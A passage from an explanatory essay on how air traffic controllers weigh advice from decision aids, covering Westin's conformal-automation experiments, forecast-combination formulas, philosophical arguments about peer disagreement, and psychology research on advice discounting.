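|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
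| Mean response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |
| Mean agreement (standardised) | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |

Controllers accepted their own solutions 18 percentage points more often than their colleagues', a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = .005). Westin reports that, in relative terms, they accepted conformal advice nearly 33% more often. They still accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions.

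Controllers also answered about a second sooner when the advice was their own. Part of this gap arises because they took longer to reject advice (6.9 seconds on average) than to accept it (4.7 seconds), and they rejected more of their colleagues' solutions. But the gap remains when acceptances and rejections are compared separately. They accepted their own solutions in 4.4 seconds and a colleague's in 5.0, and rejected their own in 6.0 seconds and a colleague's in 7.2.

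The last figure surprised Westin, who had expected controllers to dismiss an obvious mismatch quickly. He suggests that some of the rejected "conformal" advice was actually a poor match, so controllers could dismiss it quickly. A simpler explanation is that controllers checked the advice before rejecting it, and an unfamiliar solution takes longer to check. If so, controllers also spend the extra second on unfamiliar advice that they accept.

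Traffic complexity, which the researchers varied by changing the number of aircraft, affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in the more complex scenarios and 57.0% in the simpler ones. Westin interprets this to mean that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. This seems plausible and fits the earlier finding that operators turn to automation when they are less confident of coping alone. However, each complexity level had its own two scenarios and conflicts, so the conflicts themselves may explain some of the difference.

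After each scenario, controllers rated how far they agreed with the recommendation, whether or not they had accepted it. They agreed more with their own solutions than with a colleague's, by about 0.6 standardised points in simple traffic and 0.3 in complex traffic, although the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant (p = .095). The larger gap in simple traffic suggests that controllers are choosier about method when they have more time.

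### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers were most struck by how often controllers rejected their own solutions. Westin's thesis reports 64 rejections out of 256, or 25%. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, reports 61, or 23.8%, and another chapter of the thesis gives the corresponding acceptance rate of 76.2%. Only the higher count fits the published total of 337 accepted recommendations, of which 192 were conformal and 145 nonconformal. With 61 rejections, the total would be 340. Three recommendations seem to have changed category between analyses. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but 25% is the figure consistent with the other results.

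These rejections have several possible explanations. Controllers may be inconsistent, and by the fourth week may no longer have wanted the solution they chose in the first. They may be biased against automation, or reluctant to take advice from anyone. They may not have understood what the aid recommended. The procedure may also have contributed, because the controllers had already practised on these conflicts when the advice came, and the researchers had invited them to look for something better.

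By a rough calculation, inconsistency could explain the whole result only if controllers had changed their minds in well over half of the conflicts. Suppose a controller always accepts advice that matches what she would do now, and accepts any other advice 56.6% of the time, as with a colleague's solutions. She would then accept 75% of her own earlier solutions if about 42% of them still matched her present choice. That rate of inconsistency seems high for a professional, although it depends on how small a difference counts as a change of mind.

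In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three of these explanations with 14 Swedish controllers. They used the same replay method with a new conflict, in which two aircraft crossed at right angles.

#### Whether the advice seemed to come from a person

Researchers gave five experienced controllers recommendations, attributing some to automation and others to an air traffic controller. Each set included both conformal and nonconformal advice. If the controllers were biased against automation, they should have rejected more of the advice attributed to it.

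The five participants accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations. The one they rejected was conformal and labelled as automated. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one wrote that there had been no reason to distrust the suggestions. The group was too small and the acceptance rate too high for the study to support or rule out a bias.

In the questionnaires, the controllers compared the two sources directly and thought the human's solutions slightly safer and more efficient. The largest difference was on which source solved conflicts more as they would have done themselves. The average answer leaned 19% towards the human, although both sources had given the same solutions. Two of the five controllers were neutral on every question, so this average reflects the views of three people. Still, it suggests that how similar advice seems to the user's own method depends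 partly on who the user thinks is giving it. If that holds more widely, a controller could see an automated recommendation as less like her own method than it is.

#### Whether controllers could see how the solution worked

Nine trainees used two versions of the display. The simpler one marked the headings that would cause a conflict at the aircraft's current speed. The richer one covered the aircraft's whole range of speeds, and its triangular danger zones showed more clearly where the other aircraft were. If the Shannon controllers had rejected their own solutions because they did not understand them, the richer display should have raised acceptance.

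The trainees accepted 26 of 36 recommendations, at the same rate with both displays. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal recommendations (77.8%) and 12 of 18 nonconformal ones (66.7%). A difference of two recommendations is weak support for the first experiment's result. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) reports that the effect of conformance among the nine trainees was not statistically significant.

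The trainees nevertheless preferred the richer display. They found it more cluttered, but said it helped them understand why the aid had suggested a solution. This was a rather weak test of understanding, because both displays showed which manoeuvres were safe but neither showed why the aid recommended one safe manoeuvre over another. A controller advised to slow A could see that this would work without knowing why the aid hadn't suggested turning B instead.

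The conformal advice may also have stopped matching the trainees' own methods when they used the richer display. The researchers had recorded the trainees' solutions on the simpler display, but trainees tended to use speed changes more on the richer one. A person's "own method" depends partly on her tools, so a new display can make a conformal aid nonconformal.

#### Whether controllers solve the same conflict the same way

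The third explanation, inconsistency, has the most support. All 14 controllers had already solved the right-angle conflict four times without advice, in disguised versions. Westin and colleagues compared each controller's four solutions and found that how consistent they were depended on what counted as the same solution.

The researchers tried several definitions of when two solutions were the same. One was based on the details of the command, such as which aircraft the controller moved and which way it turned. Another was based only on which aircraft passed behind the other, so turning B behind A was the same as turning A in front of B. A third was based on whether the first aircraft the controller moved went behind or in front of the other, so turning B behind A was the same as turning A behind B.

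Every controller was consistent in at least three of the four repetitions by at least one definition, and ten were consistent in all four. Seven regularly sent the aircraft they moved behind the other, four sent it in front, and three did each equally often. But only three regularly turned the same aircraft to the right. In the thesis, Westin extended the analysis to the unaided solutions from all three experiments and similarly found that controllers were consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not in details, such as the direction and size of the turn. Controllers also disagreed with one another, so an aid matched to an individual differs from one that suits the group.

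This matters for the rejections because the Shannon experiment defined conformance largely by the details of a solution. A replay reproduced the aircraft, type of change and direction that a controller had chosen in the first week, which are the features she was least likely to repeat. This makes the 42% in the calculation above more plausible. The definition could also wrongly count a colleague's solution as different from the controller's own, since advice to move the other aircraft might still leave the two crossing in the order she wanted. Both kinds of mistake would make the measured effect of conformance smaller than the real one.

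Inconsistency is still only a plausible explanation. A controller who turns an aircraft by 20 degrees one week and 30 the next might be equally happy with either, and she would then have no reason to object to a replay of the first solution.

Asking controllers for their preferences would not have settled what counts as their own method. Seven of the 14 had regularly sent the same one of the two aircraft behind the other. When the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none of the 14 chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. A designer who relied on interviews could have built an aid that conflicted with how controllers worked in practice.

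### Acceptance without accuracy

Westin made every recommendation in these experiments safe so that differences in reliability would not affect the controllers' trust and obscure the effect of conformance. Controllers therefore could not make a mistake by rejecting a colleague's solution or avoid one by accepting their own, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance could occur. The results show which advice controllers were willing to use, but not whether they would have noticed an unsafe recommendation, or noticed it sooner if it looked unfamiliar.

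Westin warns that a conformal system can influence acceptance and trust independently of its performance and reliability. His main experiment is good evidence for the claim about acceptance, since both kinds of advice resolved the conflict and controllers still favoured the conformal advice. The claim about trust is an inference, because the researchers recorded acceptance, agreement, response time and difficulty at Shannon, but not trust.

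The warning matters most when the controller has made a mistake. If she has overlooked a third aircraft in B's path, an aid that imitates her may recommend the same turn, and its agreement may discourage her from looking again. Advice to slow A instead might prompt her to compare the two solutions.

Westin reproduces a list of arguments that Kirwan and Flynn drew up when they were considering aids based on controllers' strategies. One argument against such an aid is that it will make the same mistakes as the controller, and one in favour is that controllers will find it easier to tell when something has gone wrong. Both can be true because they concern different failures. If the aid has a faulty speed for an aircraft and recommends something bizarre, a controller who is used to seeing her own kind of solution will probably notice. But if the aid's method has the same flaw as hers, its advice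 will look normal to her.

Westin accepts that a perfectly conformal aid would not improve on the controller's solutions, but says she may decide faster and with less effort, and may be willing to use a system she would otherwise reject. He also points out that individually matched aids could make teamwork harder. Controllers hand traffic over to one another and need to understand what a colleague is doing, which is easier if everyone works in roughly the same way.

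Westin and colleagues propose that a new aid start by matching the controller's methods and gradually depart from them as she comes to trust it, until it is teaching her better solutions. The experiments did not test this, and the reasoning has a gap. When the aid begins to depart from her methods, its record will consist mostly of cases in which the two agreed. Unless she also gets evidence about its different solutions, she will be trusting them only because its earlier ones resembled her own.

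### Advice that looks unnatural

The nonconformal advice at Shannon came from other controllers. It was unfamiliar to the person receiving it, but a human professional had chosen it under the same conditions. An optimising algorithm may recommend manoeuvres that no controller would choose, and replays cannot show how controllers would respond to those. (Researchers in the later MAHALO trials used a learned aid instead of replays.)

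Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) write in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers expect standard traffic flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, but that designers find these preferences very hard to write into the formula an algorithm optimises. The algorithm's solutions can therefore satisfy every mathematical constraint and still look erratic or robotic, which reduces trust. Kent and colleagues present this as background, without measurements, so it is better evidence of what designers expect than of how controllers behave.

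Kent and colleagues' system, Agent Mallard, chooses from a library of strategies based on controllers' expertise and simulates each candidate before using it, varying the wind and how quickly pilots respond. In early walkthroughs with British controllers, its behaviour fitted expert reasoning. Like CORA, it matches the profession's methods rather than those of the individual controller. The simulation is sensible because it checks whether a manoeuvre is safe separately from whether it looks right. Kent and colleagues note that simple rule-based agents generally assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar situation, an assumption that can fail when solving one conflict creates another further along.

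Controllers can also have practical reasons to dislike an odd-looking solution. Kent and colleagues say that such solutions can be hard to express in the standard phrases controllers use over the radio, and that some learned systems make continual small adjustments to heading or speed, which create too much work for pilots. The Shannon simulation left out these problems because its controllers sent instructions by data link rather than by voice. In a working control room, one controller might reject an optimised manoeuvre because she cannot put it into a clear instruction, while another might reject it only because she would have done something else. Both decisions lower the acceptance rate equally, although the first controller has found a real defect in the advice.

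## How much weight accurate but unfamiliar advice deserves

Every recommendation in the Shannon experiment was safe, so the controllers lost nothing by preferring their own solutions. When one answer is better than the other, a user who gives sound advice too little weight can end up with the worse one. The right weight depends on how accurate the user and the aid are, and on how often they make the same mistakes. The figures in the examples are hypothetical.

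### Combining two estimates

Suppose the controller estimates that aircraft A will reach the crossing point in 200 seconds, and the aid's estimate is 220. The weight of advice, w, is the fraction of this 20-second difference by which she revises her estimate toward the aid's. Her revised estimate is 200 if w is 0, 210 if w is 0.5, and 220 if w is 1.

Forecasters worked out the best value of w because they wanted to merge predictions from different models. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, writes that most of them regard studies by Reid and by Bates and Granger, from the late 1960s, as the seminal work. (Bates and Granger's own example combined two statistical models that predicted how many miles passengers would fly in 1953.) The best weight on the advice is

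w = (s₁² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the user's and the aid's errors, roughly their typical size, and r is the correlation between those errors. If r is 0, knowing the user's error on a given case doesn't help predict the aid's. If r is close to 1, the user and the aid nearly always err in the same direction, and their larger errors occur on the same cases. The formula assumes that neither source is too high or too low on average.

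*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university course notes, gives the derivation. If the two errors are e₁ and e₂, the combined estimate is wrong by (1 − w)e₁ + w·e₂. Its average squared error is therefore

(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

The best w is the one that makes this expression smallest, and setting its slope to zero gives the formula.

If the controller and the aid both have typical errors of 10 seconds, w is 0.5 whatever the correlation, so she should average the two estimates. But the benefit depends heavily on r. The average has a typical error of 7.1 seconds if r = 0 and 9.5 seconds if r = 0.8, because independent errors are more likely to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Equally accurate advice is therefore more useful when its errors are independent of the user's, even though it deserves the same weight.

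The main argument for taking unfamiliar advice seriously is that an aid that works differently from the controller may not make the same mistakes, whereas one that works as she does probably will. However, a different method does not guarantee independent errors. The controller might judge an aircraft's arrival by eye while the aid calculates it from a model of the aircraft, but if both rely on the same wind forecast and it is wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

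*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) measures the effect of such overlap by treating a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the example with r = 0.8, the controller and the aid are together equivalent to only about 1.1 independent estimates. Adding more aids would not help much. If all of them were equally accurate and had the same correlation with her and with one another, the typical error of the average would never fall below about 8.9 seconds.

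When one source is more accurate than the other, it should get more weight, but the less accurate one should usually still get some. If the controller's typical error is 10 seconds, the aid's is 6 and r = 0, the best weight on the advice is 0.74. If the two error figures are reversed, the best weight is 0.26. In both cases the combined estimate has a typical error of 5.1 seconds, which is lower than that of either source alone.

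Correlated errors change these weights a good deal. With the more accurate aid, w reaches 1 when r is 0.6, so the controller's own estimate adds no information. At r = 0.8 the formula gives 1.3, which would take her past the advice to 226 seconds. This follows from the assumptions, because if she and the aid tend to be wrong in the same direction, and she by more, then an estimate of hers below the aid's suggests that the aid's is a little low as well.

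Users rarely know the three quantities precisely, so acting on a weight of 1.3 would usually be unwise. Suppose that both typical errors are really 10 seconds and r is 0.8, so that w should be 0.5. If the controller believes that the aid's error is 12, the formula gives the advice a weight of 0.08. If she believes it is 8, the formula gives a weight of 1, which means adopting the advice outright. Either misjudgement would add at most half a second to her typical error compared with taking the average, because averaging two such similar estimates reduces error only slightly.

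Forecasters have met the same difficulty with real data. Elliott, an economist, notes that simple averages have long done well against combinations that use estimated correlations, as Bates and Granger themselves noticed. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also starts with the observation that "optimal" weights perform poorly on new data, but it offers a correction that makes them competitive. Equal weight is therefore a sensible default for a user who has no firm evidence that she or the aid is more accurate. When a long record shows that one is much more accurate, equal weight loses too much accuracy.

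### Choosing between two answers

A controller cannot average two manoeuvres. If she turns B half as far as she intended and slows A half as much as the aid recommends, the two aircraft may reach the crossing point at the same time. She has to choose one solution, so the question is how often she should choose the aid's over her own.

The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers, such as whether two aircraft will come too close unless somebody acts. Suppose the controller is right 70% of the time and the aid 85%. If their errors are independent, the aid alone is right in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% of cases, and the controller alone is right in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. They therefore disagree in 36% of cases, and the aid is right in 71% of those. If they are just as accurate but are both wrong in 12% of cases, rather than the 4.5% expected from independent errors, they disagree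 in only 21% of cases, and the aid is right in 86% of those.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong in 12% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 36% | 21% |
| The aid is right when they disagree | 71% | 86% |
| They are right when they agree | 93% | 85% |
| At least one of them is right | 95.5% | 88% |

A controller who knew only these figures should follow the aid in every disagreement, which would make her right 85% of the time in either column. To do better, she must be able to tell when the aid is the one in error. The last row shows the accuracy she would reach if she could always tell, which is 10.5 percentage points higher than the aid alone when errors are independent, but only 3 points higher when they overlap.

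Overlapping errors therefore make the aid's answer more trustworthy in a disagreement and the partnership less valuable. They also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, an answer they share is right 93% of the time, so the controller's agreement is real evidence that the aid is correct. In the second column it is right 85% of the time, which is no better than the aid's answer without her. (An aid that shifted towards its user's answer would make agreement more common and less informative.)

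Whether a controller should overrule the aid when she doubts its answer depends on how reliable her doubts are and how often the aid is wrong when they disagree. Suppose that in disagreements a quick check gives her reason to doubt 60% of the aid's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Over 1,000 decisions with independent errors, she would doubt about 63 of the aid's 105 wrong answers and 26 of its 255 right ones. If she kept her own answer in those cases and otherwise followed the aid, she would be right in 71% of them, and her overall accuracy would rise from 85% to almost 89%. With overlapping errors, the aid would be wrong in a smaller share of disagreements, and the same check would give her reason to doubt 18 of 30 wrong answers and 18 of 180 right ones. Overruling the aid would then be right only half the time and would gain her nothing.

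### Whether disagreement counts against the adviser

These calculations take the aid's accuracy as known. A controller may feel that a disagreement is itself a reason to lower her estimate of that accuracy, because she has worked through the conflict and the aid's answer looks wrong to her. Philosophers have debated whether this reasoning is sound, mostly using disagreements between epistemic peers, who are equally good at judging the matter and have the same evidence.

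Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a share and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than usual. Christensen argues that each should become much less sure of their own figure and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right, because the disagreement is equally strong evidence of a mistake by either friend.

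Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports a similar conclusion with the example of two equally good judges who watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed, then after many disagreements she could conclude that she had the better record and was the better judge, even though she had learned only that they disagreed. A controller could make the same mistake by counting each unfamiliar recommendation as a probable error and then citing the count as proof that the aid is unreliable.

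Elga's rule covers advisers who are better or worse than the user as well as peers. When the user learns of a disagreement, her confidence that she is right should equal the chance she would have given herself, before thinking the question through, of being right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. For the controller who is right 70% of the time and the aid that is right 85% of the time, that chance is 29% if their errors are independent and 14% if they overlap. Finding her own reasoning convincing after working through the conflict should not by itself raise either figure. Christensen makes this point about two weather forecasters, who each knew in advance that they would have a convincing argument for their own forecast in any disagreement.

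Circumstances can raise or lower the controller's confidence in the aid. In Elga's example, someone who knows that a friend cannot think clearly in hot weather should trust the friend less on a hot day. Similarly, once aircraft A starts to climb, the controller should judge the aid by its record with climbing aircraft, not its overall average.

The weight advice deserves also depends on what the adviser knows. Elga describes a weather forecaster whose judgement he trusts completely but who does not know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the forecast she would make if she knew about the seeding, not the one she actually gives. If a pilot has just told the controller by radio that A cannot slow down because of a technical fault, the controller should ask what the aid would recommend with that information. She can reject its advice for this reason without doubting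 its method.

Christensen also considers a disagreement that arises from method, which is closer to the controller's problem. Two doctors study the same patient and literature. One gives more weight to simplicity and puts 65% on the simpler of two theories of the illness. The other gives more weight to fit and puts 65% on the theory that fits the data slightly better. Christensen thinks it is unstable for each doctor to keep his or her own view while calling both weightings reasonable, especially if the theories call for different treatments. If a doctor believes that his colleague's weighting generally leads to equally accurate beliefs, he has no reason to think that his own is more accurate this time. If he believes that it generally leads to less accurate beliefs, he should say that her weighting is worse.

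An unfamiliar method is therefore a reason to discount an aid's advice only if the user has grounds to think the method is less accurate. This argument concerns questions of fact, such as whether slowing A will keep the aircraft apart. It does not require a controller who wants to minimise monitoring to move towards the advice of an aid that minimises fuel burn, because the controller may accept the same facts about two manoeuvres and still rank them differently from the aid.

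#### Kelly's reply

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference, ignores the evidence they started from. Suppose the evidence supports only a 20% chance that some claim is true, and one peer arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. Splitting the difference puts both at 50%, and it would do so even if the evidence had supported 80%. On this view, what they ought to believe depends entirely on what they already thought. Kelly finds it even stranger that two peers could misread evidence for 30% as supporting 70% and 90%, settle on 80%, and count as reasonable.

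Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. The peer who was right should still move somewhat towards the other's view, because she cannot be certain that she was right. In Kelly's example, a mathematician has a valid proof that every colleague rejects. She should lose some confidence even though the proof is sound, but she need not move halfway towards the first colleague who objects, because a proof is very strong evidence.

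Kelly also answers Elga's argument about the races. He says that the argument works against a policy of favouring oneself in every disagreement, but that the total evidence view allows someone to favour her own answer only when the evidence actually supports it.

Christensen returned to the dispute in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, where he defends a principle he calls Independence. Under it, people judging how far to trust someone else's belief about a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about that claim. Otherwise they could dismiss any number of experts on the ground that the experts were wrong. He agrees with Kelly that two people who misread the evidence do not become reasonable by compromising. He thinks a rule for responding to disagreement is meant to tell them how to handle that one piece of evidence, not to correct their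 earlier mistakes.

Kelly's view seems right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use as a rule for relying on advice. A controller who has misjudged a conflict may feel just as sure as one who has judged it correctly, so telling both to trust their reading when it is correct will not change what either does. A controller can, however, consult her record in past disagreements without first settling who is right about this one. Kelly's view is more useful in practice when the controller has evidence that does not depend on her skill at the disputed judgement. If the radar shows a third aircraft in the path of a recommended turn, she should give that more weight than any general figure for the aid's accuracy.

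### An unfamiliar method and an implausible result

All three philosophers agree that some answers deserve almost no weight, even from a good adviser. In Christensen's version, the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to dismiss this answer but not an answer of $45.

Elga counts finding an answer obviously insane as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing any arithmetic, most people would expect to be right in a dispute where the other person's answer struck them as insane. Christensen's explanation is that checking whether a share exceeds the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not done this. Kelly says that what the diner knows about the bill is strong enough to overwhelm the friend's opinion.

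On Christensen's account, strong confidence alone does not justify dismissing someone who disagrees. He imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket's number is the sum of three numbers printed on it. He adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket, finds that the total does not match the winning number, and is almost certain that she has lost. She then adds them up and says she has won. He should become much less confident, because his near-certainty depends on his having added correctly, and she is as good at adding as he is.

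Christensen also notes that if he had reached $450 himself, the same check would have made him throw the answer out. This suggests that a controller can test odd advice by asking whether she would reject it if she had reached it by her own method. Suppose the aid tells her to slow an airliner to 90 knots. She would reject that figure wherever it came from, because the aircraft cannot fly so slowly. She can be confident that something has gone wrong even if she knows nothing about the algorithm. If the aid instead tells her to slow A by 20 knots when she would have turned B, the recommendation breaks no such limit, and she objects only to how the aid solved the problem.

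Many cases are less clear, because experienced people often sense that a plan is wrong before they can say why. Elga's account suggests that this feeling deserves weight to the extent that similar feelings have proved correct before. In his variant of the restaurant story, each friend finds the other's answer absurd, but in past disputes of that kind each has had to concede about half the time, so the sense of absurdity favours neither of them. Similarly, if a controller's strongest objections have mostly been to manoeuvres that later turned out to work, those objections reflect her habits more than any fault in the aid.

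### Good reasons to prefer a familiar method

A user can accept all of this and still have good reasons to choose her own solution. For example, the aid's record may not cover the present case, since even a large record from similar traffic can provide little evidence about cases where the aid's solution differs from hers.

Suppose the aid has been right in 190 of 200 conflicts, or 95%, and the controller would have given the same answer in 180 of them. If all 10 of the aid's errors were among the 20 conflicts where they differed, it was right in only half of the disagreements, but if the errors were all among the other 180, it was right in every disagreement. Elga's rule depends on the chance that the aid is right given that a disagreement has arisen, and a controller who knows only the overall record cannot know that chance. Until she does, she has reason to give unfamiliar advice less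 weight than the aid's overall accuracy suggests, but no reason to ignore it.

A familiar plan may also be easier to correct if it starts to fail. After choosing a manoeuvre, the controller must watch whether it is working and step in if it is not. When she turns B behind A, she knows roughly where both aircraft should be a minute later and will notice if B is late. If she slows A on the aid's advice, she may not know what early trouble would look like or what to do about it.

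The chance of harm is the chance that a plan fails multiplied by the chance that the controller does not catch the failure in time. Suppose the aid's unfamiliar plan fails 10% of the time and she catches 20% of the failures. The chance of harm is then 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%. Her own plan fails 15% of the time, but she catches 60% of those failures, so the chance of harm is 0.15 × 0.40 = 6%. She is therefore safer with her own plan, even though it fails more often.

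This argument concerns which plan to use, and it gives her no reason to lower her estimate of the aid's accuracy. If she rates the advice as less likely to work because it would be hard to monitor, and then chooses her own plan because it is easier to monitor, she has counted the same consideration twice. The argument also doesn't apply to some kinds of advice. For example, if the aid only estimates when A will reach the crossing point, she has no unfamiliar plan to supervise, so accuracy and error correlation are nearly all that matter.

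How much weight the advice deserves also depends on catch rates, which nobody measured at Shannon. The assumption that people supervise familiar plans better is plausible but could be wrong in particular cases. A controller may stop watching a manoeuvre she has used many times but closely watch one she is unsure of.

Where the assumption does hold, the disadvantage of unfamiliar advice may not be permanent. If the controller practised speed changes in a simulator, or had a display showing where A should be at each moment, she might catch more of the failures. At a catch rate of 40%, the aid's plan would carry the same 6% chance of harm as her own, and at any higher rate it would be safer.

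## How people weigh advice they disagree with

People rarely know their own error rate, the aid's, or how much their errors overlap, so they must find another way to decide how much weight advice deserves. Psychologists study this with an experiment called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The adviser may be a person, a group or an algorithm.

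Because the judge commits herself to a first estimate, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, the previous section's w, from what she actually does:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a controller first estimates that an aircraft will reach a waypoint in 100 seconds, the aid estimates 140, and she settles on 110. The weight of advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way toward the aid's estimate. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, small revisions change it a lot. If the aid had estimated 102, a revision of one second would have given a weight of 0.5.

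### How much weight people give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. The description was the only factor that independently predicted how far participants moved overall. Their age, gender and culture had no detectable effect.

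When a judge and her adviser are equally accurate, the judge should move her estimate halfway toward the adviser's. Psychologists use the term "egocentric discounting" for the tendency to move less than she should. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes the classic case as one where the adviser is at least as good as the judge, yet the judge gives the advice less than the best weight. According to the chapter, a general inability to combine estimates does not explain this.

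People give better advisers more weight, but only within a narrow range. In the previous section's example, the ideal weight for the aid was 0.74 when its typical error was 6 seconds and the controller's was 10, and 0.26 when those errors were reversed. The descriptions in these experiments usually gave no error sizes, so the ideal weights are unknown. Still, 48% is too little weight for an adviser who is clearly better than the judge, and 32% may be too much for one who is much worse. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like poor resolution as well as a general bias towards one's own view.

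The averages can also hide what individuals do. If five of ten judges ignore the advice, two adopt it outright and three move halfway towards it, the mean weight is 0.35, although nobody moved 35% of the way. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues use a "dual hurdle" meta-analysis, which treats ignoring advice and adopting it as separate decisions from partial revision. The distinction matters for a controller choosing between manoeuvres, who can only adopt the advice or ignore it.

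The best-known explanation for discounting, from Yaniv, is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The controller knows why she would turn B behind A, but she sees only the aid's advice to slow A, not the reasons for it. People take more advice when they report knowing little about a subject or find the decision difficult, which supports this explanation, although Bailey and colleagues note that not everyone accepts it. Even if it is right, it does not justify the discounting, because the adviser may have equally good reasons that the judge cannot see.

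Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested another explanation, that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice from an average adviser than to the benefit of good advice. People would then treat average advisers much like poor ones, and the small gap between 32% and 37% is consistent with that. Other researchers point to motives such as a wish for autonomy or a favourable view of oneself. These explanations are compatible, and the meta-analysis does not show how much each contributes.

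### Whether distant advice gets less weight

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. Yaniv (2004) found that the weight fell as the distance grew. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) ran six experiments, reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, and found instead that participants gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance and less to advice that was very near or very far. Participants often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it.

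A lower weight does not mean a smaller revision. Suppose a judge whose first estimate is 100 gives a weight of 0.2 to advice of 110, 0.4 to advice of 140 and 0.3 to advice of 200. She moves by 2, 16 and 30, so the most distant advice changes her answer most. (These weights are invented, but Schultze and colleagues did find that revisions kept growing with distance.)

The previous section's formula for the best weight has no term for distance. If the controller knows how accurate she and the aid usually are, a larger disagreement should produce a proportionally larger revision. Discounting distant advice makes sense only if a large gap is a sign that something has gone wrong with the aid in particular, such as a corrupted speed reading. If the controller is just as likely to have made a gross error, she will discount the advice when she most needs it.

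Schultze and colleagues also found that advice close to their first estimates made participants more confident in those estimates, even when they did not revise them. The weight of advice does not capture this effect because it measures only revision. People who take agreement as a sign that they are right may also take it as a sign that the adviser is good.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

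A controller who rejects the advice to slow A never sees how it would have worked out, so she may have little evidence about the aid except how often it agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, set out what happens when people use agreement as a substitute for accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, if the judge is right with probability a, the adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

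ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The controller who is right 70% of the time and the aid that is right 85% of the time agree 64% of the time. If she judged the aid by how often it agreed with her, she would put its accuracy at 64% and conclude that it was worse than she is. In the previous section's other case, the aid was just as accurate but shared more of her errors, so the two agreed 79% of the time and she would put its accuracy at 79%. She would put the accuracy of an aid that copied all her answers at 100%, although it would be right only 70% of the time.

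She can do better by considering her own confidence. If she is 80% sure of her answer and the aid disagrees, she should give the aid's answer a 20% chance of being right, and if she is only 55% sure, a 45% chance. Disagreements on difficult cases then count only slightly against the aid. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. She can even use it to learn that the aid is better than she is, if she is right more often when she feels confident and the aid's errors are independent of hers.

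#### Three experiments with dots

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use this heuristic. Participants saw two boxes of about 200 dots each for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. They gave an answer and rated their confidence, heard the opinion of one of several virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer and rating. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time before advice. Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

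In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' answers were independent of the participants' own. Advisers who were right 80% of the time influenced participants more than those right 60% of the time, with or without feedback. Agreement and confidence were adequate guides to how accurate an adviser was.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. The researchers controlled how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. Over ten decisions, of which a participant would typically get seven right, the four advisers behaved like this:

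| Adviser | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

The two middle advisers differed only when the participant was wrong. One then usually offered a correction, while the other usually repeated the mistake. Participants who received no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did have some effect on how far participants revised their answers, but agreement had a larger one.

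Participants who heard the feedback tone trusted accurate advisers more, but when two advisers were equally accurate, they still put more trust in the one that agreed with them more often.

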